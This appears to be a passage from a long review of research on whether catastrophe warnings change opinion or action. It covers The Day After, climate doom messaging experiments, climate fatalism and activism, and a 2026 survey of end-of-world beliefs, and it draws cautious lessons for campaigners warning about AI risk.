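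Nelson and Slem offer a better explanation of why the film might not change views on arms control. Their students' views went together with other beliefs that the film didn't address, such as whether the Soviets wanted arms control and whether America needed nuclear superiority. Two people can agree that a nuclear war would be unbearable but disagree about whether both countries should freeze their arsenals or America should build a stronger deterrent. Overpeck describes two families whom a television news programme interviewed about the film. The Bartons, who supported a freeze, called it a slap in the face for complacent people, while the Levys, who supported deterrence, called it propaganda. Both families thought it argued for disarmament, and neither family changed its mind.

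Adams found only one shift, and it favoured Reagan. The share of respondents who declined to name either Reagan or Walter Mondale, a Democratic presidential candidate, as more likely to preside over a nuclear war rose from 47 percent before the film to 58 percent afterwards. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986), the published version of the study, calls this a "rally-round-the-flag" effect, meaning that people support their leader when they feel threatened. That label overstates the result, since more respondents had only declined to choose between two politicians.

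Adams polled again in 1987 around *Amerika*, an ABC series about life under Soviet occupation. The series had hardly any effect on opinion, though it could have been expected to shift views the other way. According to EPPC (1987), a conservative think tank, 45 percent thought military spending was too high before the series, and 42 percent of viewers thought so afterwards.

### How viewers differed from non-viewers

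All these studies are complicated by the fact that people chose whether to watch. Suppose half of those who plan to watch already count nuclear war among their main concerns, compared with 30 percent of those who don't plan to. A survey taken only after the broadcast would find a 20-point gap between viewers and non-viewers, even if the film had no effect.

Miller and Quarles (1984), in *Dramatic Television and Agenda Setting*, tried to account for differences between people who chose to watch and those who didn't by asking whether they intended to watch. They interviewed 92 adults in Knoxville, Tennessee, before the broadcast and 232 after it. Viewers talked about nuclear issues more than non-viewers did, but Miller and Quarles attributed this to the kind of people who chose to watch. They concluded, however, that watching made people more likely to name nuclear issues as a primary concern.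 Viewing made no difference to how important people considered nuclear war when asked to compare it with inflation, unemployment, crime and military involvement abroad.

Schofield and Pavelchak, and Nelson and Slem, compared each person's earlier and later answers, so they did not count someone who had been worried all along as having changed. Adams looked for a shift that age, education, sex or party might have obscured, and found none. Feldman and Sigelman considered newspaper reading and conversation as well as viewing.

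One problem remains with these methods, because non-viewers could not avoid hearing about the film. If the publicity raised concern by 10 points in everyone and the film added 2 more among viewers, comparing the two groups would show an effect of 2 points, which is correct for the film but far too small for the film and publicity together. The publicity may also have affected non-viewers differently from viewers. Steyaert (1985), in *When Imagination Defies Television*, tested 63 students before and after the broadcast and gave questionnaires to another 316 who had not seen the film. Non-viewers became more favourable towards nuclear warfare, perhaps because the publicity had made them think about it without the film's images. Most other studies found nothing similar.

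### What people did

ABC received 1,075 calls straight after the programme, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Citizens, scientists, US officials respond to 'The Day After'*. Of these, 662 supported the film, 393 were negative and 20 asked for information. That is about one call for every 93,000 viewers.

White House operators spent a day tallying calls, but their tallies are a poor guide to opinion. The forms, which survive in the Reagan Library's *Telephone Call Tally Sheets (Comments)* (1983), include a script. Operators were to tell callers that nothing mattered more to the President than preventing nuclear war. They were then to ask whether he was on the right track in trying to reduce the number of nuclear weapons, a question to which a supporter of the freeze could easily answer yes.

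Fiske, drawing partly on a 1985 article by Schofield and Pavelchak, reports no flood of letters or calls to the White House, Congress or the media. More people did contact antinuclear groups, mostly for information. In Lawrence, the Kansas town at the centre of the film, more than 500 people attended a candlelight vigil, but a local group had organised it in advance. The predicted panic didn't happen, and the hotlines for distressed viewers received few calls.

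### Psychic numbing

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton used the term psychic numbing to explain why people who expected to die in a nuclear war did so little about it. He had interviewed survivors of Hiroshima, who described shutting off their feelings to keep going among so many dead. He later argued that people who merely lived under the threat of nuclear weapons did something similar, blocking the emotions that should go with knowing what the weapons could do.

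In one Pittsburgh survey, people put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetime at one in three on average. About 70 percent of Americans rated their own chances of surviving one as poor, up from about 40 percent in the 1950s. Yet most seldom worried about nuclear war, and hardly any wrote to a politician or joined a group. Fiske compares them to a friend with cancer who had a one-in-three chance of dying and went on with her normal life, which some people called brave and others called denial.

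Fiske favours a simpler explanation than Lifton's. Most people take little part in politics on any subject, and few thought they could influence nuclear policy. Someone who sees no way to help has little reason to think about the danger every day, and need not be suppressing anything. Antinuclear activists had only somewhat stronger views than everyone else, but they thought about nuclear war far more often and believed citizens could prevent it. Survivalists, who built shelters and stored food, believed nobody could prevent the war but that they could live through it. Fiske also warns that alarmed researchers too easily assume everyone else is alarmed and hiding it.

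Rabow, Hernandez and Newcombe (1990), in *Nuclear Fears and Concerns among College Students*, looked for denial among 288 students in the United States, Britain and Sweden and found no sign of it. A questionnaire may not detect feelings that people hide from themselves, so this doesn't refute Lifton's idea of numbing. But the idea is hard to test, because calm people can be counted as numb and upset people as no longer numb. If numbness were the main obstacle to action, one would expect a film that upset so many viewers to have led to more action.

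A distinction between concern and despair fits the evidence better. Powell describes a 1986 study by Greg Diamond and Jerald Bachman, who analysed a decade of surveys of American high school seniors. Students who often worried about nuclear war tended to be interested in politics and willing to take part. Those who thought annihilation likely and doubted that humanity would survive tended to be alienated and uninterested. The two attitudes were unrelated. These are only correlations, and despair about nuclear war may have been a symptom of wider unhappiness.

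### Whether the film changed Reagan's mind

Even if the film didn't change most voters' opinions, it could still have changed policy by influencing the president. Reagan watched a tape of it at Camp David on 10 October, six weeks before the broadcast. Reagan (1983), in *Diary Entry*, called it "very effective" and wrote that it "left me greatly depressed". He did not write that it had changed his mind about nuclear policy, as some later retellings claim. He wrote that America must do all it could "to have a deterrent & to see there is never a nuclear war", which was already his policy. On 18 November he described the film as "anti-nuke" propaganda and planned to "take it over" to argue for keeping the same course. Secretary of State George Shultz appeared on ABC right after the broadcast to make that argument.

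Craig (2023) argues that the events of autumn 1983, including the film, led to "a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy". Reagan did give a conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union in January 1984, and in 1987 he signed a treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev that abolished a class of missiles, including the Pershing II.

But Reagan had other reasons to worry. In early November NATO had rehearsed the steps to nuclear war in an exercise called Able Archer 83, which Soviet leaders may have mistaken for preparations for a real attack. Bangor Daily News' *Lessons from Reagan 1983 war scare* (2013) says Reagan learned from this scare that Soviet leaders might fear the West more than he had realised. In the same diary entry of 18 November, he called the Soviets "paranoid about being attacked" and described a "most sobering" briefing on American plans for nuclear war. He already knew the scale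 of the danger. History News Network's *Reagan's Nuclear War Briefing Declassified* describes papers prepared for a 1982 briefing that predicted up to 80 million American losses. In April of that year Reagan had said publicly that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought.

Overpeck finds no immediate effect on Reagan's foreign policy. Reagan went ahead with the Pershing deployment, and Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on such missiles three days after the broadcast. He also sped up research on missile defence, a programme he had announced in March. The film may well have deepened a dread he already felt, and that dread may have made him readier to negotiate when Gorbachev came to power in 1985. His diary is good evidence that the film upset him, but it can't show what he would have done if he hadn't seen the film.

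### The film as a model for AI campaigners

Some AI campaigners now treat the film as a success. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) list it, citing Schofield and Pavelchak, among films that raised an issue's salience and mobilised the public. They add that it affected opinion and policy on nuclear weapons. They doubt that warnings of extinction from AI can do the same, because in 1983 many people still remembered the Second World War.

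They are right about salience, although the effect was brief and was due in large part to news coverage. The claim about mobilisation is weaker, because Schofield and Pavelchak measured what people intended to do, and the actions researchers could count were mostly requests for information. The studies contradict the claim about opinion, if it means opinion on policy. The claim about policy depends on the disputed case of Reagan. The film also had advantages that a warning about AI might lack. Most Americans already agreed with the freeze campaign's main demand, and its local groups had viewing parties, speakers and telephone lines ready before the broadcast.

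## Warnings of climate doom and their effect on action

Campaigners argued for years about whether to frighten people about climate change. Some thought that only fear would move voters and governments, while others thought that fear made people give up. Psychologists have tested frightening climate messages on tens of thousands of people, and no other kind of catastrophe warning has been the subject of so many experiments. They can choose at random who reads a message, which nobody could do with the American audience of *The Day After*.

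### Frightening pictures and dire messages

*Fear Won't Do It* (O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole, 2009) is the best-known evidence cited by opponents of using fear in climate messages. It reports two studies of how people responded to images of climate change. Frightening images caught people's attention and made the problem seem important, but also tended to make it seem remote and beyond anyone's control. Images of practical steps, such as saving energy at home, made people feel more able to help. O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole concluded that fear is generally a poor way to get people personally involved. Both studies relied on people's own accounts of how the images made them feel, which are weak evidence of what they did afterwards.

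In 2011 Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer proposed that dire warnings can also make people doubt the science. Many people believe that the world is basically fair. Climate change threatens that belief because it will hurt children who did nothing to cause it. People can keep the belief by deciding that the danger isn't real.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* describes two experiments. In the first, 97 students rated how far they agreed with statements that the world is just, such as "by and large, people get what they deserve". They then read a news article that began with facts from the United Nations climate panel. Half of the students read a version that ended with apocalyptic consequences, and the other half read one that ended with possible solutions. Those who read the apocalyptic version became more sceptical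 about global warming, especially if they believed strongly in a just world. But that version left out the solutions, so either the fright or the lack of a remedy could have caused the change.

In the second experiment, 45 volunteers unscrambled sentences before watching a video that showed innocent children in danger from global warming. Half got sentences suggesting that justice always prevails. The others, according to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, got sentences suggesting that it often doesn't. Those who had read that justice prevails were more sceptical after the video and less willing to change their habits. Since everyone watched the same video, the experiment tested the effect of belief in a just world rather than of fear. With 22 or 23 people in each group, only a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations or more would have been statistically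 significant, twice the average effect that Tannenbaum and colleagues found for fear appeals. An experiment this small will usually miss a realistic effect and tend to exaggerate any it detects.

### Larger tests

Feinberg and Willer later helped question their own result. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021) judged the original experiments too small and planned to repeat them with 6,860 people.

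In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) first retested three highly cited strategies on 3,216 people and found only limited evidence that they persuade. They then tested the ten most-cited messages on 13,544 Americans. Six changed several attitudes, by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none of the ten increased donations to environmental causes.

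*Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information* (2025) tested whether information about climate change backfires among sceptics. In the experiment, 935 climate sceptics read either a newspaper article on climate change or a control article. Those who read about climate change became slightly more concerned. Their belief that the problem is urgent rose by 0.23 standard deviations, although an index that also covered policy support, personal action and donations rose by only 0.07. Sceptics therefore don't generally seem to become more sceptical when they hear about climate change. Very dire warnings could still backfire, since newspaper articles may be less bleak than the ending Feinberg and Willer wrote.

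Evidence that frightening people about climate change moves them to act is also mixed. Skurka and three colleagues found in 2018 that a threatening message about climate change made young adults see more risk and feel readier for activism. Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues, in *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*, repeated the experiment with the same materials and a similar sample and found neither effect. Geiger (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, tested two messages on 10,527 people. The first, that scientists agree humans are causing climate change, corrected many misperceptions (d = 0.47) and slightly strengthened people's beliefs. The second added that scientists agree climate change is a crisis, and it worked no better.

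### A gloomy message in 63 countries

The largest experiment compared a message of doom with ten alternatives. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) analysed the answers of 59,440 people in 63 countries who had passed attention checks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of 11 interventions or to a control group, which read a passage from Charles Dickens's *Great Expectations*. One intervention was a pie chart and a statement that 99 percent of climate scientists agree on the cause of climate change. Another gave examples of protests that had worked, and a third asked people to write a letter for a child to read in 2055.

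People in the gloomy intervention were asked how they felt about climate change before and after reading a bleak text with pictures. The text said that climate change was happening much faster than scientists had thought. It told anyone worried mainly about polar bears and rising seas that they were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". Much of the wording closely follows "The Uninhabitable Earth", a widely discussed 2017 magazine essay by the journalist David Wallace-Wells.

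Vlasceanu and colleagues then measured four outcomes:

| Outcome | Most effective intervention | Effect of the gloomy message |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change (0–100) | Making it feel closer to home, +2.3 points | Smaller than 2.3 points |
| Support for climate policies (0–100) | The letter to a child, +2.6 points | No fall on average, but a fall among people with low or moderate belief |
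| Willingness to share climate information | The gloomy message, +12.1 points | +12.1 points |
| Trees planted (0–8) | None did better than the control group | Fewer trees |

People already rated their belief in climate change at about 86 out of 100 on average, which left little room for any message to raise it. This high starting point also helps explain why average policy support didn't fall, even though it fell among people whose belief was below about 65. A campaign in a place with many sceptics could therefore have worse results than the worldwide average.

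The rise in sharing is by far the largest effect in the table, but it concerns a single tip. Participants read that people can cut their food-related emissions by 60 percent if they leave meat and dairy out of two meals in three, and said whether they were willing to post this on social media. Vlasceanu and colleagues excluded the third of participants who didn't use social media from this result. The gloomy message made people more willing to share a practical suggestion, but the experiment didn't test whether they would share the gloomy message itself.

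### How the same message can raise sharing and lower effort

Planting trees took more work than agreeing to share a tip, which takes a few seconds. Participants had to search a page of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. For each page they finished, the researchers paid for a real tree, up to eight. Participants could stop at any point, and about half completed all eight pages.

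One explanation for the fall is that reading the gloomy message left people less time to plant trees. Suppose a woman is willing to spend 15 minutes on the survey. The questions take her nine minutes, and each page of numbers takes one minute and plants one tree. If she reads Dickens for a minute, she has five minutes left and plants five trees. If she spends four minutes reading a warning instead, she has two minutes left and plants two. In either case, she has time to agree to share the tip.

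Another explanation is that the message makes action seem futile. Someone who has just read that the coming terrors are worse than almost anyone imagines may conclude that planting a single tree makes no difference. In Witte's terms, the message increases perceived threat and reduces perceived response efficacy. That should deter people from tedious work more than from sharing, which takes so little effort that it can seem worthwhile even if it is unlikely to help.

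Agreeing to share might also make people feel they have done their part. Vlasceanu and colleagues think this unlikely, because people who were willing to share planted more trees than people who weren't, in all 12 groups. But that correlation is weak evidence, since people who care more about the climate will do more of both. Agreeing to share could still have led each person to plant slightly fewer trees than they otherwise would have.

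The time explanation has the most support. The interventions that reduced tree planting also took the longest, and they included the letter to a child and an appeal to work together, neither of which is especially gloomy. But some of the reductions remained when Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time each intervention took. A lack of time also can't explain why none of the messages that Voelkel and colleagues tested increased donations, because giving money takes only a moment.

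*Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, published in 2025, compared many strategies for changing behaviour and found that some worked, but telling people the size of their own carbon footprint, one of the most popular, did not. In a forecasting exercise linked to the 63-country experiment, behavioural scientists could not accurately predict the effects on tree planting. In that experiment, Vlasceanu and colleagues also didn't measure protest, voting or letters to politicians, which matter more to climate policy than the clerical work participants did to have trees planted.

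### How many people think it is too late

The best-known figure on climate despair comes from *Climate anxiety in children and young people* (2021). Hickman, Marks and colleagues surveyed 1,000 people aged 16 to 25 in each of ten countries, including Nigeria, India, Brazil, Finland and the United States. *How children make sense of climate change* reports that 56 percent of respondents believed that "humanity is doomed" and about 60 percent were very or extremely worried. *Hope and Fear*, a 2026 survey of Californian teenagers, cites the 2021 survey's findings that 75 percent found the future frightening and 39 percent were hesitant to have children.

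The figure of 56 percent is easy to misread because of how the question was worded. The data scientist Hannah Ritchie quotes it in *Young people feel like they have no future due to climate change*. It asked whether climate change "makes you think" a list of things, including "humanity is doomed". A teenager who had that thought once could truthfully say yes. So could one who thinks humanity is doomed unless governments act, and who marches every Friday to make them act.

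The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Are Canadians Climate Doomers?* comes closer to measuring fatalism. In a national survey of 1,431 Canadians in August and September 2025, only 11 to 12 percent believed that climate action no longer matters, though up to 37 percent of users of the social network Bluesky did. The two surveys covered different countries and ages, so the gap between 56 and 12 percent is not evidence of a decline. Much of the gap probably reflects the difference between feeling doomed and thinking that action is pointless.

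Canadians estimated that 42 percent of their fellow Canadians had given up, more than three times the real share. News reports about despair may contribute to this mistake. The World Economic Forum (2023), for example, described "it's too late" as the dominant climate myth worldwide, ahead of claims that the science is wrong. The mistake could discourage action. Someone who wants a carbon tax but thinks that four in ten voters have given up on stopping climate change has less reason to campaign for one.

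### Whether fatalism lowers action

In surveys of more than 50,000 people in 48 countries, fatalism and inaction tended to go together. People who saw climate change as dangerous were more likely to change their behaviour and more willing to pay to address it, while those who thought it unstoppable were less willing to do either and less supportive of climate policy. But reluctance to act could also lead to fatalism. A man who doesn't want to give up his car may find it convenient to believe that it is too late. A randomised experiment could test whether fatalism causes inaction, but researchers would have to persuade people that climate change is unstoppable, which raises ethical problems.

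The evidence is mixed on how expecting the end of the world on religious grounds affects climate attitudes, according to *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity* (Saunders, Pomati and Pidgeon, 2026).

*I have no future*, an article on how to counter "climate doomism", argues that climate fatalists misunderstand the science. The damage grows with warming, so cutting emissions still helps after the world has missed a target. Warming of 2.5 degrees is worse than 2 but better than 3. There is no point at which climate policy stops making a difference, whereas fatalism could be accurate about an asteroid that nobody can deflect.

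Distress is different from fatalism, and often has the opposite relationship with action. Someone can lie awake worrying about the climate and still think a new law would help, while a fatalist thinks nothing can be done and may not be worried at all. *Climate change hopefulness, anxiety, and behavioral intentions among adolescents* cites a growing number of studies that link climate anxiety with environmental action, but also notes that intense anxiety can be paralysing. Cause and effect are hard to separate, since activists spend a lot of time reading bad news, which could make them anxious. In a survey of 418 people in Britain, those who felt more fear about the climate were more supportive of climate policies, and those who felt more dread were less supportive. The researchers used "dread" to mean an overwhelming fear with a sense of inevitability, so it combines distress with fatalism.

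People can doubt that their own actions help the climate without feeling hopeless. In *Estimating the impacts of climate distress amongst an Australian youth population*, published in 2026, 91 percent of the young people said they were worried about the effects of climate change, and 71.5 percent did not believe that their own actions were making a difference. Yet "hopeless" was among the emotions they reported least. They may simply have been realistic, since one person's recycling has no visible effect on the climate. Someone can recognise this and still think that governments could do a great deal.

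### Activists who expect the worst

Uysal, Martinez and Vestergren (2024), in *The horror of today and the terror of tomorrow*, studied what makes people willing to join climate protests in Germany, where police had begun to treat some protesters more roughly. In four studies with 1,027 participants in total, they distinguished the existential risk of doing nothing about the climate from the political risk of protesting, such as arrest or police violence.

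In the second study by Uysal and colleagues, of 298 people, those who saw a greater existential risk were more willing to take peaceful action, such as attending a demonstration or joining an organisation. Each extra point on the five-point risk scale went with about a third of a point more willingness. Perceived risk had no clear link with willingness to block factories or damage property, but people who expected arrest or violence were somewhat more willing to do those things. Uysal and colleagues suggest that if the police will be rough with everyone, protesters may as well choose the tactics they think work best. The link may also run the other way, since people who already planned to block a factory would have good reason to expect arrest.

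Identifying as a climate activist predicted both kinds of action much better than either risk did. Once Uysal and colleagues took it into account, believing that people can solve the problem together made no clear difference. This poses a problem for theories like Witte's, in which people's response to a threat depends on their sense of efficacy. It suggests that people protest partly because of who they are and whom they know.

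Uysal and colleagues then tried to change the perceived risks with invented newspaper articles. Readers of a frightening climate article rated the existential risk at 3.93 out of 5, and readers of a reassuring one at 3.87, a difference small enough to be chance. An article about police violence did make people expect more of it, but didn't change their willingness to protest. The participants were mostly young, left-leaning volunteers, and those in the first two studies did not, on average, think of themselves as activists. The "existential" questions asked about the extinction of species and harm to people's lives, but not about the end of humanity.

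*Green Apocalypse* (Kvandal and Levy, 2025) examines climate activists who expect catastrophe. Its title refers to a story found at the most pessimistic end of the climate movement, around groups such as Extinction Rebellion, which began its campaign of civil disobedience in Britain in 2018. In this story, the fossil fuel lobby is to blame for a catastrophe that has already begun and that almost nothing can stop. People who resist together may still save themselves, but perhaps only morally or spiritually.

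Some people who believe this story protest, though one might expect them to stay at home. One of Extinction Rebellion's slogans was "Hope dies, action begins", and an activist told the sociologist Diana Stuart that people who know how bad things are have nothing to lose. Kvandal and Levy explain this by comparing protest to ritual. People perform more rituals when they face dangers they can't control, because doing something in exactly the right way restores a feeling of control. The story makes activists anxious, and protesting together relieves the anxiety. Kvandal and Levy compare this with Max Weber's account of Calvinists, who believed that God had already decided whom to save and worked hard to reassure themselves that they were among the chosen.

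Such a story can hold a group together. It gives members a common enemy, and the sacrifices they make, such as risking prison, prove their commitment to each other. It can also turn despair into a sign of loyalty. Members of a Swedish network that expected society to collapse dismissed optimism as "hopium" and discouraged one another from expressing it. Most importantly, the story changes what counts as success. People who march to do their duty, rather than to stop global warming, succeed by turning up, so a new temperature record gives them no reason to quit. These activists are fatalistic about the climate but not about their own conduct, so a model that measures efficacy only by the effect on the climate will underestimate how much they are prepared to do.

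One reason for caution about this account is that Kvandal and Levy draw on interviews, websites and other people's surveys, and did not test whether protest reduces anxiety. Interviews with active members also leave out anyone who lost hope and quit. Even among climate activists, only a minority believe the full story. In one international survey of them, 27 percent expected mass extinctions that would include humanity, while 49 percent thought humanity still had a chance.

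Kvandal and Levy also use the word "ritual" for some actions that have an ordinary political explanation, such as Greta Thunberg's 2019 voyage across the Atlantic in a racing yacht. The voyage let her avoid flying and brought her worldwide publicity, which is useful to a campaigner whether or not she finds the trip calming. Extinction Rebellion had practical aims too. Its demands included that the British government declare a climate emergency, and the House of Commons approved such a declaration within days of the group's large London protests in April 2019.

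### How far the climate evidence applies to AI

People can already see climate change in floods and hot summers. In a global survey that the World Economic Forum commissioned, more than half of adults said it had already severely affected their lives. Most people's beliefs about climate change are too settled for one message to change them much. Far fewer people have a settled view on whether AI could cause human extinction. A single message might therefore change beliefs about this by more than the best climate messages did, which was about 2 points, though a rival message might change them back just as easily.

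Climate campaigners can also recommend remedies that everyone has heard of, such as solar panels, carbon taxes and planting trees. There is no equally familiar remedy for the risk that AI may kill everyone, and experts disagree about whether a treaty or a pause would work. How much this difference matters depends on why the gloomy message reduced tree planting. If it made the effort seem futile, a warning about AI should discourage effort even more. If reading it merely used up people's time, there is no reason to expect a larger effect from a warning about AI, and a short one might do no harm.

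Climate change and AI also differ in how closely opinion follows party loyalty. Saunders and colleagues describe political affiliation as central to how Americans see climate change. AI has not divided the parties so neatly, and the founders of Public First, the network that backs stricter AI rules, come from both of them. Warnings about AI may therefore meet less partisan resistance. This advantage could be smaller than it sounds, because Voelkel and colleagues found that climate messages worked about equally well on Democrats and Republicans, although the parties start from different levels of concern.

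The gap between easy and demanding action is more likely to apply to AI, because it doesn't depend on anything peculiar to the climate. Signing a petition or sharing a video about AI is as easy as sharing a tip about meat, and campaigners who count signatures and views could easily overestimate how many people would give up a weekend for the cause. Pollsters could also repeat the confusion over the word "doomed". Someone who says AI will probably destroy humanity might have stopped following the news or might be organising a march, and pollsters would have to ask whether they think action still matters to find out which.

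## What Americans and Canadians believe about the end of the world

In March 2026 four psychologists published a questionnaire that separates the belief that the world will end soon from beliefs about who will end it and whether anyone can influence the outcome (Billet, White and colleagues, 2026, *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*). They developed it in six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada, and used it in mid-2025 to survey 1,409 Americans. They preregistered the survey, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data so that they couldn't quietly adjust either to fit the results.

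### The End of World Beliefs Scale

Earlier studies mostly asked how near people thought the end was. The new scale has 25 items and covers five dimensions:

- Closeness is how soon a person expects the end.
- Human cause is how far the person thinks human actions will bring it about.
- Divine cause is how far the person thinks God or another supernatural force will do so.
- Personal control is how much influence people think they have over what happens.
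- Emotional valence is whether they expect the end to be good or bad.

Believing that humans will cause the end of the world and believing that God will cause it are separate dimensions, so a person can score high on both. For example, a Christian might believe that God has planned the end and that human wars will bring it about. According to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026), the five dimensions also differ from general pessimism, fatalism and anxiety about death.

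In DW's *American apocalypse* (2026), Billet says that some people use "the end of the world" to mean human extinction, while others mean the collapse or transformation of civilization, or the destruction of the Earth by something like a comet.

### How many people expect the end in their lifetime

Felton's *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End* (2026) reports that 28.9 percent of respondents in the American survey agreed that the world would end in their lifetime. Felton extends the figure to Canadians, but it comes only from the American sample. UBC News' *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* (2026) reports that Canadians think about the end of the world in similar ways, but that the research team did not test whether Canadians' beliefs are linked to different responses to global risks.

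Other American polls have produced similar numbers. *Why is JD Vance Talking about the End Times?* (Neiheisel and Djupe, 2026) cites a 2022 Pew survey in which 39 percent said humanity was living in the end times. In Neiheisel and Djupe's own surveys, 33 percent in 2021 and 29 percent in 2023 agreed that "we are currently entering into the prophesied End Times". The questions differ too much for these polls to confirm one another. For example, an atheist who expects a nuclear war next year could think the world will end soon but reject the word "prophesied", and a Christian could believe that the end times have begun and will last for centuries.

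Few of these people seem to expect human extinction. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which only 3.1 percent of participants thought humanity would die out within 100 years. That fits the Christian and Muslim teaching that people outlive the end of the world.

Billet and colleagues recruited Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. Jews and Muslims make up only a few percent of American adults, so the survey probably overrepresented them to have enough for comparison. The 28.9 percent figure may therefore differ somewhat from the national share.

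Beliefs differed widely between religious groups. StudyFinds reports that Muslims had the highest average scores on all five dimensions. Among Christians, evangelicals were the most likely to expect the end soon, to expect God to cause it and to think it would be good. Nonreligious people were the least likely to expect the end soon or to think God would cause it, but they were about as likely as everyone else to think that humans could cause a global catastrophe. Younger people generally held stronger end-of-world beliefs than older people, except among evangelicals and Muslims.

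According to the paper, as quoted by Felton, political orientation and socioeconomic status each explained less than 6 percent of the variation in beliefs about the end of the world, and ethnicity and gender each explained less than 2 percent. In the Pew survey, 45 percent of Republicans and 33 percent of Democrats said they were living in the end times, so the belief was common in both parties.

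### How these beliefs relate to risk

Billet and colleagues randomly assigned each American participant to one of five categories of global risk:

- economic, such as a debt crisis
- environmental, such as natural disasters
- geopolitical, such as nuclear war
- societal, such as a pandemic
- technological, such as AI or disinformation

Participants rated how severe the risk was and how much of its harm they were willing to tolerate. They also said whether they would support three extreme actions to deal with it: spending 10 percent of the country's gross domestic product (GDP), imposing martial law, and overthrowing the government and social order.

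The table combines the results reported by StudyFinds, by Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, and in a university press release, UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?*

| Belief | Responses that went with it |
|---|---|
| The end is near | Higher perceived risk, more support for extreme action |
| Humans will cause it | Higher perceived risk, more support for extreme action |
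| God will cause it | Less support for extreme action |
| I have some control over it | More tolerance of risk, more support for extreme action |
| It will be good | More tolerance of risk, more support for extreme action |

End-of-world beliefs explained about 15 percent of the variation in perceived risk and 16 percent of the variation in tolerance. Suppose people rate a risk on a 100-point scale, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Guessing the average for everyone would typically be wrong by about 20 points, and taking each person's end-of-world beliefs into account would reduce that to about 18.4. This relationship is strong for a survey of attitudes, but it does little to help predict what any one person thinks.

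StudyFinds misleadingly contrasts the 15 percent with the figure of less than 6 percent for political conservatism. The smaller figure describes how well conservatism predicts end-of-world beliefs, not perceived risk. Petrova gives better evidence that the beliefs matter in their own right. The relationships remained when the researchers accounted for conservatism, neuroticism, religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking.

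Still, some of the 15 percent may come from measuring the same opinion twice. Someone who says humans will soon destroy the world with nuclear weapons has more or less already said that nuclear war is a severe risk.

The last row of the table puzzled the researchers, since people who look forward to the end have little obvious reason to prevent it. Billet told DW that people can tolerate frightening threats if they believe that they have a part to play and that a utopia will follow. This explains their tolerance better than it explains their support for extreme action. That support may partly reflect which actions the study asked about, because someone who expects a better world to replace this one might want to overthrow the social order whether or not that would reduce the risk of a pandemic.

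The results are less precise for AI. Only about 280 people judged technological risk, one of the five categories, and some of them may have been thinking mainly about disinformation, which was among the examples they saw alongside AI. The figures of 15 and 16 percent cover all the categories together. In a group of 280, a correlation has a margin of error of about 0.12, so the survey could easily miss a moderate difference between technology and the other risks. Still, Billet includes AI among the dangers that people who expect the end in their lifetime fear more and would pay more to stop, which is a reason to expect the general pattern to hold for AI.

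### Two people who expect the end soon

Two hypothetical Americans, Ines and Walter, both expect the world to end within 20 years. Ines, who has no religion, thinks people will destroy civilization with AI or nuclear weapons. Walter, an evangelical deacon, thinks Christ will return on a date God has already chosen. If Congress proposed spending 10 percent of GDP, more than $3 trillion a year, on preventing an AI disaster, Ines would support the plan because people are building the dangerous machines and could stop. Walter might find AI just as alarming, but he would doubt that any amount of money could change God's timetable.

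Suppose people rate the plan from 0 to 10, and those who don't expect the end give it an average of 4. Expecting the end soon adds 1 point, blaming humans for it adds another, and expecting God to cause it subtracts 2. Ines, who blames humans, then gives the plan 6, and Walter, who expects God to cause the end, gives it 3. Their average is 4.5, so a researcher who asked only how soon they expect the end might conclude that timing hardly affects the ratings, even though expecting it soon raised both scores by 1 point.

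Walter believes people can't change when the world will end, but he may not be passive. He probably expects a better world afterwards, and in the survey that expectation went with more support for extreme action. Some of his beliefs could therefore make him more willing to act, and others less. Real believers can be just as hard to classify. Neiheisel and Djupe describe a recent interview in which Vice President JD Vance said he wouldn't be shocked if the end times had begun. He added that they might be months or thousands of years away, and that "we've got a lot of work to do right now".

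In the survey, people who expected the end soon were more willing to support drastic measures. This is evidence against some earlier researchers' view that people who expect the end simply care less about the future. In the UC Irvine release, however, Billet also says that dread of a climate apocalypse undermines young people's motivation to tackle climate change. The survey did not test that claim, and its result for people who expected the end soon suggests the opposite.

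### Why the survey can't show cause and effect

Billet and colleagues questioned each person only once, so fear of AI may have led people to expect the end of the world, rather than the reverse. Participants also only reported whether they would support policies such as higher taxes or martial law, without having to live under them. Approving of an extreme policy on a questionnaire is very different from committing a crime, although commentators such as Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, connect apocalyptic belief with violence.

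*It's the end of the world and I feel fine* (2016) reports five studies of how people react to predictions of humanity's end. In two of them, people who firmly believed in an immortal soul were less resistant than others to an article predicting it. In the other three, thinking about symbolic immortality, such as living on through one's children or work, made believers in the soul more resistant to scientific evidence of a coming end. One explanation is that a soul can survive the end of humanity, while symbolic immortality needs people who remember.

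### Whether extinction is worse than near-extinction

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked people to compare three outcomes: peace, a war that kills nearly everyone, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to say that the bigger difference was between peace and the first war. He thought it was between the two wars, because only extinction rules out all future generations.

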